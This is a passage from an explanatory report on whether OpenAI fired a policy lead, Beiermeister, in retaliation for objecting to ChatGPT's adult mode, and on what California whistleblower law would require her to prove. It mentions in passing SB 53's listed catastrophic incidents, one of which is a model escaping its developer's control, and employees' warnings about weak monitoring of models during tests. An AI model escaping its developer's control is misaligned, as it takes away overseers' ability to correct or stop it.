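### Dissent that OpenAI tolerated or heeded

Many OpenAI employees have criticized the company or its leaders and kept their jobs. According to Korbak and colleagues, 394 employees signed Pacing the Frontier, a July 2026 petition asking the US government to support tools for deliberately slowing AI development. Bot Mutiny, citing CNBC, reported that the three fired researchers had all posted on X in September in favor of pacing or about safety concerns. Hundreds of their colleagues had publicly supported the same cause, so that support alone is unlikely to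 explain why OpenAI fired these three.

The researchers' letter is also evidence against a long-standing pattern. They wrote that until the week of their firing, employees "could raise safety concerns and disagree openly." They were publicly protesting against OpenAI, so they had little reason to flatter it. Their description covers January 2026, when OpenAI fired Beiermeister, though they worked in research and may not have known how executives treated critics of a consumer product. It also seems to conflict with Wang's remark about earlier suspicious exits, but both could be true if OpenAI tolerated most disagreement and occasionally removed someone for it.

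Staff pressure appears to have changed at least one decision by a senior leader. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million in 2025 to Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums) that backs pro-AI candidates. The group expected another $25 million from them in 2026, but Brockman backed out. Some employees saw the money as an attempt by OpenAI's leaders to block AI regulation, according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026).

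In May 2026, employees pressed Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, about the super PAC at a tense meeting, according to an employee quoted in Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. On June 1, chief strategy officer Jason Kwon showed staff a blog post on the subject, according to internal Slack messages reported in Semafor by Lovely (2026) in *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down*. OpenAI said in the post that no outside political group spoke for it. It added that employees were free to take part in politics in a personal capacity, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Really Doesn’t Like the Attention Its Co-Founder’s Political Donations Are Getting*.

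Ten days after the post, Brockman told staff that he felt "terrible" that the super PAC had become "so much of a distraction for people here." He had no plans to give more. The following month, it emerged that seven employees had donated more than $215,000 to a rival super PAC that supports tighter safety rules, according to Fearn (2026), in *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President*. All seven were openly funding the side opposed to their president, and they still worked at OpenAI when Fearn wrote about them.

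Lovely's headline credits the employees with forcing Brockman to retreat, and his message supports that. But the second donation was due in the first quarter of 2026, so he had already missed the date by the May meeting. He may have had doubts before then, or staff may have started complaining earlier.

The episode is also only partly comparable to the dispute over adult mode. Brockman said the donation was personal, and abandoning it didn't require OpenAI to give up a product. The employees objected as a group, which made them harder to punish than one executive who opposed a launch the chief executive had publicly promised. OpenAI also shelved adult mode after staff, advisers and investors objected, but its business priorities had changed by then.

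OpenAI has also overruled critics without firing them. Months before the Hugging Face breach, two employees warned executives that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. According to the congressional letter that Constantin described, executives replied that the tests had to move quickly so the models could ship on time. OpenAI had similarly carried on with adult mode in January despite its advisory council's objections.

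### Why the cases don't add up to a pattern

Journalists are much more likely to cover the firing of a safety researcher than that of a salesperson, and they rarely write about a critic who stays in the same job. A list drawn from news stories will therefore contain many fired critics whether or not OpenAI treats critics worse than anyone else. KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week* grouped Beiermeister's firing with a researcher's resignation over advertising and an engineer's post about AI's threat to jobs. Readers could easily see a trend in the three cases, though only Beiermeister had been fired.

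Some overlap between critics and fired employees is also bound to happen by chance. Suppose, purely for illustration, that OpenAI fires 2% of its employees each year for ordinary reasons. Among the 394 who signed the petition, that would be:

394 × 0.02 ≈ 8 people a year

A reporter could accurately describe all eight as safety advocates fired by OpenAI, even if nobody at the company cared about the petition. The problem is worse for people whose jobs involve looking for risks. Beiermeister and the three researchers raised concerns as part of their work, so OpenAI could hardly have fired any of them without firing someone who had raised concerns.

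Finding out whether critics fare worse would require comparing how often OpenAI fires them with how often it fires similar employees who don't object. The comparison would need to account for seniority and include accusations that ended in a warning. OpenAI has most of the necessary records but hasn't published them.

There are also fewer independent cases than people fired. OpenAI fired Korbak, Wang and Balesni in the same week and described a single investigation, and it fired Aschenbrenner and Izmailov together. Excluding Beiermeister's own case, that leaves two episodes, two and a half years apart. Different people may also have made the decisions. Korbak said OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, but nobody has publicly identified who decided to fire Beiermeister.

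The October firings came nine months after Beiermeister's, so they are weak evidence of what executives were thinking in January. If evidence emerged that OpenAI had retaliated in October, the firings could still reveal a lasting attitude toward critics. For now, Aschenbrenner's claim that the company punished him for an internal warning makes retaliation against Beiermeister slightly more plausible, though hundreds of employees dissented and kept their jobs, which is slight evidence against it.

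OpenAI's reply to members of Congress may eventually provide a fuller list of cases. Constantin reported that twenty House Democrats, led by Representative Greg Casar, asked OpenAI on October 29, 2026, whether it had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns, and requested an answer by November 13. Outsiders could judge Beiermeister's case much better if OpenAI listed every employee it had dismissed after they raised such concerns, with the reason for each dismissal, than if it simply answered "no", which would only repeat its earlier denials.

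## What the law would require to prove retaliation

Beiermeister does not appear to have filed a lawsuit or a complaint with a government agency over her firing, but she may still have time. California employees generally have one year to file a retaliation complaint with the state, according to the California Labor Commissioner's *Laws that Prohibit Retaliation and Discrimination*, so her deadline would be early January 2027. They usually have about three years to sue under the state's main whistleblower law.

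Employment in California is normally "at will," meaning an employer can fire someone for any reason or none, unless a contract limits that power or the law forbids the reason. If OpenAI fired Beiermeister only because executives were tired of her objections to adult mode, the firing might have been unfair but legal. Forbidden reasons include an employee's sex, a protected family or medical leave, and a report of suspected lawbreaking. A claim that OpenAI punished her for her objections would depend mainly on whether they amounted to such a report.

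### Which objections the law protects

Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code forbids employers to retaliate against employees who disclose information that they have "reasonable cause to believe" reveals a violation of a law or regulation (Justia, *CA Labor Code § 1102.5*, 2024). The employee must disclose it to a government agency, someone with authority over them, or a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem.

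Beiermeister reportedly told colleagues about her objections, and whether the law protects those complaints would depend largely on which colleagues she told. A warning to her boss or to a colleague who could fix the child-safety systems could be protected, but a complaint to a colleague without that power probably would not be.

What she said matters just as much. The examples in this table are invented, because her actual words are not public.

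| What she might have told her boss | Likely treatment under section 1102.5 |
|---|---|
| "Some users will become dependent on adult mode." | Probably not protected, because it is a judgment about a product |
| "Teenagers will get in, and launching like this would be illegal." | Possibly protected, but the violation has not happened yet |
| "ChatGPT is already producing illegal material about children." | Probably protected, if she had reasonable grounds for believing it |

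The second example is difficult because OpenAI had not released adult mode. The ban on punishing disclosures covers information that "discloses a violation," which most naturally means one that has happened or is happening. A separate part of section 1102.5 can apply before a violation occurs, because it protects an employee who refuses to take part in an activity that "would result in" one. Beiermeister's lawyers could have relied on that part if she had refused to approve an illegal launch, but nobody has reported that she refused to do anything.

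Adult mode also would not clearly have broken child-protection law. The main federal law on child pornography covers images, not written stories, although an obscene story can break other laws. A California law on companion chatbots, in force since January 1, 2026, requires operators to take reasonable steps to keep the chatbots from showing sexually explicit images to users the operators know are minors, or telling those users to engage in sexual conduct. It does not clearly cover explicit text sent to a 15-year-old whom the software has mistaken for an adult.

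Beiermeister's belief about the law would have to be reasonable, but not necessarily correct. In December 2025, a California appeals court ruled that a reasonable belief was enough for a worker who had wrongly accused an employer of violating the Equal Pay Act, as Ettinger (2025) explains in *Employee bringing a whistleblower retaliation claim under Labor Code section 1102.5(b)*. The worker earned less than colleagues doing similar work and did not realize that the act covers only pay gaps based on sex, race or ethnicity.

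But the court relied partly on how easily an official Q&A could mislead someone without legal training, according to Human Resources Director's *California court expands whistleblower shield when workers misread pay laws*. Beiermeister led a team that followed legislation closely and could consult OpenAI's lawyers, so a court might expect her to know more about the law.

OpenAI could not defeat the claim just by arguing that raising risks was part of her job. Section 1102.5 applies "regardless of whether disclosing the information is part of the employee's job duties." The law firm Proskauer describes a case in which a judge rejected the same defense where the employee's work included identifying compliance risks. CalChamber's *Whistleblower Protections* notes that the law also protects people whose employer believes they may report a violation. Beiermeister could therefore have a claim if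 executives fired her because they feared she would go to a regulator, even if she had no plan to do so.

On October 14, 2026, eight state attorneys general announced lawsuits accusing OpenAI of various illegal activities, and many of the claims resemble those Meta had recently settled, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). These suits would help Beiermeister only a little, because the test is what she had reason to believe when she spoke, months before the states sued.

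### What each side would have to prove

The California Supreme Court set out the test for these cases in 2022. Wallen Lawson, who managed a sales territory for the paint maker PPG, said a supervisor had ordered him to tint slow-selling paint the wrong color so that the store would have to sell it at a deep discount and PPG would avoid buying it back. Lawson complained twice to the company's ethics hotline. PPG later fired him, citing poor performance, and a federal judge ruled against him because he had not shown that this reason was a pretext.

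Justice Kruger's opinion in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes, Inc.* (2022) rejected that approach. An employee must show that retaliation for protected activity was more likely than not a "contributing factor" in the firing, even if it wasn't the only factor or the main one. If the employee succeeds, the employer must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have fired the person anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. This standard is harder to meet because the employer must show that its account is highly probable.

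Beiermeister would therefore not need to prove some commentators' claim that the discrimination complaint was a pretext. She could win even if OpenAI sincerely believed the complaint. In the example of the three executives, one who favored a warning let the dismissal go ahead out of irritation with Beiermeister's arguments about adult mode. If those arguments included a protected report, that report contributed to the firing. OpenAI would then have to show that it would have fired her even without that irritation, which would be hard because two of the three executives had favored a warning.

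But employers do win under this test. In the case Proskauer describes, the company had documented the employee's poor performance for years before the whistleblowing began, and the judge ruled for the company without a trial. A former Sacramento County analyst also lost before trial because the county had undisputed evidence that it would have fired her anyway, according to SHRM's *Terminated Employee Cannot Bring Whistleblower Retaliation Claim to Trial*.

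OpenAI's best evidence would be a serious, well-documented complaint and records showing that it had fired other senior managers for similar conduct. It would not necessarily have to prove that Beiermeister discriminated, because an employer can make an honest mistake and still have had a legitimate reason for firing someone. A careless investigation would make it harder to believe that the mistake was honest.

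Besides lost pay, Section 1102.5 allows a penalty of up to $10,000 for each violation, payable to the employee, and lets a court order the employer to pay a successful employee's legal fees. According to Littler's *Courts Clarify California Whistleblower Law*, an appeals court held in July 2025 that an employer can avoid paying those fees if it proves it would have made the same decision anyway.

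### The 90-day presumption

Under section 98.6 of the California Labor Code, a court also presumes retaliation if an employer punishes a worker within 90 days of protected activity, unless the employer rebuts the presumption. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 497* (2023) describes the bill that added this rule. Section 1102.5 doesn't contain the presumption, but section 98.6 also covers conduct protected by the chapter that includes section 1102.5, according to Justia's *CA Labor Code § 98.6* (2024). Whistleblowers can therefore argue that the presumption applies to them.

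If OpenAI fired Beiermeister by January 12, 2026, any protected report she made after Altman's announcement of October 14, 2025, would fall within the 90-day period for the presumption of retaliation. A report from the summer of 2025 would not, although she could still try to prove retaliation without the presumption.

OpenAI could respond with evidence that it fired her over the discrimination complaint, and the presumption alone would then probably not win her the case. The presumption also applies only to protected activity, so it would not help her if she had only called adult mode a bad product.

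### Why SB 53 probably does not apply

The whistleblower rules in SB 53, California's law on the most advanced AI models, took effect on January 1, 2026, days before the firing. They protect employees who report that a developer has violated SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a "catastrophic risk."

SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly. It covers only the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon, carrying out a major cyberattack or escaping its developer's control. Exposing teenagers to erotica could harm many of them, but it would not be an incident of this kind, and neither would emotional reliance that developed in thousands of separate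 conversations.

The rules also protect only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, another term that SB 53 defines narrowly. Some of Beiermeister's work may have fit that description, since her team covered many kinds of misuse, but her reported objections to adult mode did not concern such incidents. She probably also raised those objections before the rules took effect. She could still use section 1102.5, which SB 53 doesn't replace.

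### The law on the allegation against her

Federal and California law protect men from sex discrimination on the same terms as women. The US Supreme Court confirmed this for federal law in June 2025 in *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services*. Marlean Ames, a heterosexual woman, said her employer had denied her a promotion and then demoted her because of her sexual orientation, giving the promotion and her old job to gay colleagues. Lower courts ruled against her because she hadn't offered the extra evidence they required from members of a majority group, which was evidence that her employer was the unusual kind that discriminates against the majority. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that requirement.

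Hanson Bridgett's *2026 California Labor Employment Update* (2025) lists *Ames* among the year's new rulings on what employees must prove under Title VII, the federal law against job discrimination. The decision probably changed little in California, where federal courts had not generally required the extra evidence, but it gave employers everywhere less reason to treat a man's complaint as weaker than a woman's.

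To win a discrimination case, Beiermeister's colleague would have to show that OpenAI treated him worse in his pay, duties, promotion or some other part of his job, and that his sex was a reason for it or, in California, a substantial motivating factor. A manager who treats everyone badly does not break this law. The colleague would sue OpenAI rather than Beiermeister, because individual managers generally aren't personally liable for discrimination. This liability gives a company a financial reason to act on a complaint, whether or not it is also annoyed with the manager.

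OpenAI could have fired Beiermeister for conduct that fell short of illegal discrimination, because an at-will employer can set stricter rules than the law does. But if it punished her more harshly than a man accused of the same thing, she might have a sex discrimination claim of her own. Nobody has reported whether it did.

### How Kim v. xAI turns warnings into a legal claim

Devin Kim's lawsuit against xAI suggests what Beiermeister would need to prove retaliation. Kim filed it in June 2026, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns* (2026). The table compares Kim's complaint with what is public about Beiermeister.

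| | Kim's complaint | Public information about Beiermeister |
|---|---|---|
| Dates of warnings | From December 2024 to September 2025 | None |
| People warned | Kim's supervisor Jimmy Ba, the head of legal, Elon Musk and others | Unnamed colleagues |
| Written evidence | A report on racial bias in Grok, sent to the legal department in August 2025 | None |
| Laws named | Laws on weapons information, AI discrimination and consumer protection | None |
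| Reason for the firing | Ba allegedly said the safety project was "not working out," then kept changing the reason | Sex discrimination, according to unnamed people |

Kim also describes a suspicious sequence of events. On Friday, September 12, 2025, Kim updated Musk on the safety project, and a demonstration was due the following week. Ba fired Kim the next Monday. When Kim called Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser, into the meeting, Hendrycks said there was no basis for the dismissal. If Hendrycks testified to that, a jury would have evidence from someone other than the plaintiff.

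The complaint says that Kim believed xAI was breaking the law, but it mostly describes Kim asking for stronger safeguards, not telling managers that a particular practice was illegal, so xAI could argue that these were disagreements about a product. The written report on bias is harder to dismiss that way, since Kim sent it to the company's lawyers. A ruling on this point would help in judging Beiermeister's case, where the same argument would probably come up.

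Kim's lawyers also use consumer protection law, arguing that Kim believed xAI was misleading customers by presenting Grok as safe and unbiased. Beiermeister's lawyers could make a similar argument. Altman had publicly said that OpenAI could "safely relax" its restrictions, and if she told executives that he was misleading customers about the safeguards, she might have been reporting a violation. But no account of her objections mentions her telling them that.

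Kim also claims that the firing violated California's public policy on AI, which calls for safeguards against discrimination and bioterrorism, and that xAI acted in bad faith, partly to stop Kim's shares from vesting (becoming Kim's to keep). Neither claim depends entirely on the whistleblower law. Shares at an AI company can be worth far more than salary, so vesting dates could also matter in a dispute like Beiermeister's.

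As of early December 2026, no news outlet appears to have reported a ruling, settlement or trial date in Kim's case.

### What a lawsuit could bring out

If Beiermeister sued, her lawyers could demand documents from OpenAI and question executives under oath. The most useful records would probably be:

- the discrimination complaint, with its date and author
- the investigation file, including witness interviews and any response from Beiermeister
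- her written objections to adult mode and the replies
- messages in which executives discussed firing her
- records of her leave, including who requested it
- OpenAI's treatment of other managers accused of discrimination

The order of events could matter more than any single document. OpenAI's defense would be stronger if the complaint against Beiermeister arrived before executives had discussed removing her, and weaker if messages showed that they had decided to fire her and then looked for a reason. OpenAI might withhold parts of the investigation as confidential legal advice, but a company can lose some of that protection if it relies on the investigation to defend itself.

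The public might see very little of a retaliation case, because many employers require staff to take disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. California passed a law against making employees give up their right to sue as a condition of employment, but a court order stops the Labor Commissioner from enforcing it against arbitration agreements covered by federal law. It is not publicly known whether Beiermeister signed an arbitration agreement.

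A federal law passed in 2022 lets employees keep sexual harassment disputes out of arbitration. *SpaceX loses bid to force fired workers’ harassment case into arbitration* (Santiago, 2026) covers a recent example. Eight former SpaceX employees say the company fired them for complaining about Musk's sexually charged posts, and a federal appeals court ruled in November that they could stay in court without first having to "adequately allege" harassment, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Says SpaceX Firing Fight Can Stay Out Of Arbitration*. The law probably wouldn't help Beiermeister, because the reported accusation against her is discrimination, not harassment, and objecting to a product that writes erotica is different from complaining about sexual harassment at work.

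A settlement could also keep the evidence private, especially if it came before a lawsuit. California limits secrecy clauses that hide workplace discrimination or harassment, but those limits might not cover Beiermeister's warnings about adult mode. Even then, OpenAI could not use a company policy to stop employees from giving a government agency evidence of lawbreaking.
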